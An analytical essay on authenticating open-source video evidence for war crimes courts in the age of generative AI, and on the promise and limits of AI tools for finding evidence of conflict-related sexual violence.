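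The other example comes from Nigeria, where soldiers fired on protesters at the Lekki toll gate on 20 October 2020. A witness known as DJ Switch streamed the shooting live. The army at first denied being there, and the information minister accused her of spreading fake news. Many activists felt vindicated only four weeks later, when CNN published an investigation that supported their videos. They lacked the skills or connections to defend the footage quickly themselves. Even verification didn't end the denials, and a year after the shooting the minister was still calling it a "phantom massacre".

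Hamilton and Okeowo say the greatest need is for basic skills, such as reverse image searching, and help in local languages. Some communities told WITNESS that advanced AI visualisations would only make people more suspicious. The judges' guide explains several of the basic methods, which helps judges recognise good verification but doesn't give activists the means to verify material themselves.

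### When AI can invent the scene

In July 2025, the Fénix Foundation and the Starling Lab brought lawyers and technologists together in The Hague to work on guidance for evidence affected by AI. In *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, Rewald, Simon and colleagues argue that the Berkeley Protocol's method assumes a human source and a real link between the file and an event. Emma Irving, the early critic of the Al-Werfalli warrant, is a co-author.

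They criticize all three parts of the method. Source analysis is weaker because a forger can now easily create a fictional person with years of consistent posts. Technical analysis may miss AI alterations that leave few traces. In content analysis, streets and shadows may be consistent with one another because a generator made them so.

The last of these dangers was still partly in the future when WITNESS staff wrote *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* for the Reuters Institute. Video generators could not yet reproduce a real place well enough to pass rigorous checks, though the staff expected they would. Altering footage of a real place was already much easier. In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish. Fact-checkers matched the buildings and declared the video genuine, but detection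 specialists found blurred patches and odd movement in the blast and suspected manipulation with AI. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened, but confirming the place and the event did not settle whether the video was authentic.

Rewald and colleagues would keep the Protocol, including its sceptical mindset, its chain of custody and above all its insistence on corroboration, which they call "the ultimate defense". When AI has affected an item before an investigator collects it, they would add a "chain of generation" that records details such as the model and the prompts. A forger is unlikely to supply one, so this would mainly help with openly declared uses of AI.

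McDermott and colleagues describe two cases in which corroboration worked. In a mock hearing in 2022, the defence objected to a Twitter video of an airstrike in Yemen. Its source was unknown, its metadata was missing, and it was two videos spliced together. The judge accepted that other evidence could establish its authenticity and reliability. A doctor had treated patients after the attack, other online material supported the video, and it had appeared too soon for sophisticated alteration. In a real Dutch war crimes case, a police investigator likewise testified that the videos had appeared online on the day of the events or soon after, and the appeal court found no reason to suspect manipulation.

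Generative AI has weakened the doctor's evidence least. An early upload used to count in a video's favour because a convincing alteration took time, but a generator now needs very little. Even the doctor can confirm only that a strike injured people, not that the markings on an aircraft in the video are genuine. Corroboration is least useful when the video is the only evidence of who was responsible. Rewald and colleagues also warn that investigators may overreact and demand so much corroboration that they leave good evidence unused.

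### Guidance or new rules

Judges are free to ignore a guide, but a rule can settle which side has to justify itself when one calls a video fake. Quick (2026) argues in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. Other courts are also under pressure to act.

In the United States, Maura Grossman, a law and computer science scholar, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, proposed a special test for suspected fakes. Once a challenger showed that an item was probably fabricated, the judge would admit it only if its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has since drafted its own Rule 901(c), under which the challenger would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding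 that the item was a deepfake. A separate draft, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the committee declined to advance either draft on 7 May 2026. The committee planned further study of both issues, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). It also scheduled a symposium for that October on whether the rules were necessary. Waiting is easy to defend, since very few federal judges had faced a deepfake challenge by January 2026.

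Dashti's proposal for the ICC needs no new rule, because judges could adopt it under their existing powers. It has three stages:

1. The party offering a video explains where it came from and how people collected and preserved it, and discloses any credentials, watermarks or known use of AI.
2. A party that wants closer scrutiny gives a specific reason. Saying that videos can be faked is not enough.
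3. The judges choose a proportionate check, from asking for the file's records to hearing an expert. They exclude the video only in exceptional cases.

However, the ICC's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti answers that the accused would only have to point to a problem, not prove a forgery, and compares this to the existing duty to give notice of an alibi. An accused who gave no specific reason could still argue that the video deserved little weight. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

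The second stage may also let through more challenges than Dashti intends. Sufficient reasons could include a missing original file or, for a central video, a lack of corroboration. The original file is missing for much genuine social media footage, so a defendant could often demand closer scrutiny without any sign of fakery. A stricter test would stop more empty denials but make it harder for a defence team without experts to challenge a real forgery.

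## Using AI to search and sort evidence: Koenig's position in 2025 and since

In 2022 Koenig hoped that machine learning would reduce the number of videos people had to watch. *Digital Investigations of Systematic and Conflict-Related Sexual Violence*, which Koenig wrote alone and published in the Chicago Journal of International Law in the summer of 2025, extended that hope to crimes that are often hard to see on video.

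The only signs of sexual violence are often indirect, such as soldiers separating women and girls from men and boys, raiding a school or burning a village. None of these proves that rape occurred. In Bellingcat's *Covering gender-based violence* (2025), a recorded talk to the investigative group's online community, Koenig called such signs "proxy indicators" and thought AI might detect when several of them occurred at the same time and place.

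Koenig also described an early project of Berkeley's Investigations Lab. Lawyers were investigating abuse in a detention complex, using footage that someone had smuggled out of the country, and they told the lab not to expect to find more online. The lab found so many similar videos on YouTube that the lawyers began to think the abuse might be a crime against humanity, which must be part of a widespread or systematic attack.

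More footage isn't always enough to prove a case, though. ICC prosecutors accused Al Hassan of crimes in Timbuktu, but in 2024 the court acquitted him of every charge of sexual violence. According to Koenig, most of the judges accepted that sexual violence had taken place, but not that the evidence tied it to him. In a case like that, a search tool would have to find unit badges and commanders' statements as well as evidence of the crimes.

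### What Koenig hopes machines will do

Koenig writes of both "tech-assisted" and "machine-led" processes but doesn't define the terms or say which examples belong to each. The practical difference is probably whether software makes material easier for people to use or chooses what they look at.

Several of the examples only make material easier to use. Optical character recognition turns a scanned page into text that an investigator can search, and machine translation can translate thousands of pages in a foreign language. Software can also warn investigators before they see a graphic image, or blur it by default, which spares them some distress. The article doesn't discuss the risk that blurring will hide evidence, such as the visual signs of sexual violence around a dead body. Koenig told Bellingcat that Roméo Dallaire, who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, needed years to recognise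 those signs.

Koenig also suggests training models on the known indicators of sexual violence to flag incidents where it probably took place. Large language models could learn the coded terms that often accompany evidence of sex crimes. Object recognition could scan videos and photographs far faster than people can and detect background details they would miss. Koenig thinks machines may even prove better than humans at spotting subtle signs across a large collection.

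That last idea is a hope. Koenig reports no trial of a tool on evidence of sexual violence, and cites a general article comparing machine learning with predictive analytics for the claim that machine learning is good at finding patterns. Koenig was more cautious in the Bellingcat talk a few months earlier, saying that investigators "may not have a tremendous degree of confidence" in what a machine picked out, but that it could still complement their own work.

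Koenig also attaches conditions. Experts from the relevant fields must help develop and oversee the tools. Developers need large amounts of suitable training data, which will probably require new partnerships between public bodies and companies. Investigators need training, and judges must trust both the material and the process that produced it. Survivors' needs must come first, however good the tools become.

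### How AI-assisted review works

A typical system starts by making the evidence searchable. Speech recognition transcribes the audio, translation software puts the transcript into the investigators' language, and character recognition extracts the text from signs and captions. Object recognition labels objects in the picture, such as a rifle or a uniform, usually with a confidence score.

The system then groups duplicates so that people don't have to watch the same clip repeatedly. The hash values that investigators record match only exact copies, so the software compares a rougher fingerprint of the pictures or sound. The investigators should still keep every copy, since the earliest or least compressed one may help authenticate the video. Finally, the software ranks the videos by likely relevance, and people check them from the top. The system can use their decisions as new examples.

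Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators have 1,000,000 videos and 10,000 are relevant. On a strict setting, the system finds 90% of the relevant videos and wrongly selects 2% of the irrelevant ones. On a looser setting, it finds 98% of the relevant videos and wrongly selects 10% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant videos found | 9,000 | 9,800 |
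| Other videos wrongly selected | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Total for people to review | 28,800 | 108,800 |
| Relevant videos missed | 1,000 | 200 |

On the strict setting, people watch less than 3% of the collection, though over two-thirds of what they watch is irrelevant. The looser setting finds another 800 relevant videos but requires nearly four times as much work.

In a real case, nobody would know how many relevant videos the system had missed. Investigators can estimate the number by watching a random sample of the rejected videos, but the sample has to be large. On the strict setting, about one rejected video in a thousand is relevant, so a sample of 1,000 would contain no relevant videos about 36% of the time. The investigators might then wrongly conclude that the system had missed almost nothing. A sample of 10,000 would usually contain around ten relevant videos, which is enough for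 a rough estimate.

The missed videos may include the only recording of an attack on a family, whose case may then go no further. Others may show the accused in another town, or a different unit at the scene. The ICC's statute requires the prosecutor to investigate evidence of innocence and guilt equally, and to disclose to the defence anything that suggests innocence. But a system trained on examples of crimes may rank a video of a quiet street low, even if the video contradicts a witness.

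Few defence teams could afford to repeat a search of a million videos. Koenig told Bellingcat that defence lawyers needed a lot of support even to know the weaknesses of open source methods. Bellingcat's analysis of the Al-Werfalli footage, for example, includes an image of dark spots on the ground. Koenig said that calling them probable blood would not be enough in court, and that a lawyer would want soil samples and testimony.

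### Rare crimes and coded language

The software has been most clearly successful at finding things with a recognisable shape. In *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs*, Torres Sepulveda and Yolum describe how BuzzFeed News experimented with a model to look for unidentified prisons in satellite images of China, and how the New York Times trained one to find craters left by Israeli bombs in Gaza. Guillen Torres Sepulveda works with Koenig at the Human Rights Center, and Pınar Yolum is a professor of trustworthy AI at Utrecht University. Like Koenig, they value AI mainly because it can handle more material than people can.

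Their explanation of how these models learn suggests that Koenig has chosen one of the hardest uses for them. A model learns from examples that people have labelled, and it does well when the examples are many and varied and the labels are clear, as with pictures of cats. With a new type of weapon there are few examples, so the model performs badly and needs extensive human oversight. Footage of sexual violence is also scarce, and its labels are less clear because the indicators often have other explanations, so an alert from a model is at best a reason to investigate. A listener at the Bellingcat talk reported hearing such explanations as munitions burning the bodies, or clothes coming off when someone dragged a corpse. Koenig advised investigators to consult specialists in sexual violence and to address these explanations openly.

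Coded language causes a similar problem. Koenig's examples include the phrase "get a key" and a parking sign or the number 16 in a social media profile, either of which can stand for the letter P and advertise a pimp. All three come from trafficking, and training a model on them would do little to help it recognize soldiers' slang in another language. Most parking signs also have no coded meaning. Men who have suffered sexual violence often call it torture, so a search for words about rape may miss their accounts. The error may even occur in translation because, as Koenig told Bellingcat, language courses seldom teach words for sex.

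Errors of this kind can fall mostly on one group without changing the overall score. Suppose 9,000 of the relevant videos in the illustration are in a country's main language and 1,000 are in a minority language. If the system finds 95% of the videos in the main language and 45% of those in the minority language, it still finds 9,000 in total. Its developers can truthfully report a success rate of 90%, although it has missed more than half of the relevant videos in the minority language.

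Torres Sepulveda and Yolum are more wary of generative AI than Koenig is. Most of the older machine learning tools they describe give the same result each time for the same input. They think generative AI is too unpredictable for work that other people must be able to repeat, but they would let investigators experiment with it or use it to help set up the older tools. Koenig's proposal to search for coded terms with large language models doesn't deal with this objection. A team could reduce the problem by fixing the model's version and settings and having it only label messages, but even if its results were repeatable, the model could still miss the same video every time.

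Torres Sepulveda and Yolum nevertheless suggest using generative AI to sharpen blurred pictures and reconstruct damaged parts, provided that investigators disclose it. This seems riskier for evidence than using AI to search, because a search error leaves the original video unchanged, while a reconstructed face may contain details that the camera never recorded.

### Consent and survivors' safety

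The article also presents a new guide to the Murad Code, a set of minimum standards for gathering and using information about sexual violence in conflict. The code takes its name from Nadia Murad, a Yazidi survivor who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and it mostly assumes that investigators will meet survivors in person. The *Open-Source Practitioner’s Guide to the Murad Code* applies it to online research. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI) and Koenig's Human Rights Center released a pilot version in April 2025.

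Under the code, investigators need a survivor's express, informed consent before they use or share information. Koenig points out that online, it may be unclear whose consent they need. The person in a video may be dead or unrecognisable, and someone else may read a message sent to the account that posted it. No team could settle this for a million videos before scanning them. Koenig and two colleagues have proposed considering how the investigator wants to use the material, since using it as a lead may require a different kind of consent from showing it in court. Training a model is another use, and a survivor who would let a prosecutor watch a recording might not want a company to build software with it.

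The need for training data also conflicts with the advice to collect as little as possible. The Centre for Information Resilience's *A milestone in standards for CRSV investigations* lists data minimisation as one of the guide's core principles. The Centre, a research group that reviewed the draft, stores such material where only essential staff can see it. In most countries it is illegal even to download sexual images of children, so developers can't simply gather every relevant example. Koenig's public-private partnerships might supply more data, but they would also give more people access to it.

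Even a successful search can endanger people, because its results may amount to a list of probable victims. Koenig told Bellingcat about survivors who withdrew their testimony after online investigators spread information about what had happened to them. In some communities, exposure can lead a family to expel or even kill a survivor.

### An audit trail as a reply

Rewald and colleagues partly answer the objection that nobody can see how these systems reach their results. They call material that software has found "AI-surfaced", and ask whether anyone can rely on it if the investigator can't explain why the tool flagged it. They propose an "explainable-enough" standard. Since full transparency is often technically impossible, investigators would keep an audit trail of their tools so that others could repeat the method as far as possible. The amount of explanation required could vary with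 the type of evidence, and would change as AI became more transparent.

This seems enough for a video that the software has found. Once people have checked its source, file and content, it matters little why the software picked it, just as a tip can lead the police to good evidence whatever the informant's motive. The rejected videos are a bigger problem. A useful record of them would include the search terms, the cut-off score and the results of any sampling, and the defence would need a way to run its own search. Rewald and colleagues set no acceptable error rate. An audit may show that a system does badly in one language, but it can't recover the missing videos or settle whether survivors consented. Rewald and colleagues also warn that judges may defer too much to technically sophisticated evidence, and a long technical log could encourage that.

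### Results so far

Many organisations are already trying such tools. Impunity Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* describes a survey of more than 40 initiatives on four continents. That number shows interest in AI, but not whether any of the projects has helped to prove a crime. Transitional justice covers the trials, truth commissions, reparations and memorials that follow mass violence or dictatorship. So far, AI has mainly been used in this field to organise and analyse data, and Impunity Watch says there is very little research on how best to use it.

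Bouchebel (2026) was still unconvinced in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, which JusticeInfo published that October. To Bouchebel, AI seemed to raise more questions than it delivered in results and support for victims. That is a journalist's general judgment rather than a test of particular tools, and it doesn't contradict Koenig, whose claims are mostly about what the tools could do if people developed them properly. But it gives little sign that AI was routinely helping survivors as Koenig had hoped, more than a year after the Chicago article.

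AI may be more useful for the narrower task of searching for evidence about places survivors have already identified. The Centre for Information Resilience rarely comes across footage of sexual violence itself. It has instead used satellite data and social media to monitor detention sites identified by survivors, and then worked to establish which units and commanders were there. For this work, software would only have to find buildings, vehicles and uniforms, and examples of these are easier to collect. The results could also help connect a crime to a commander, which the prosecutors failed to do in the Al Hassan case.
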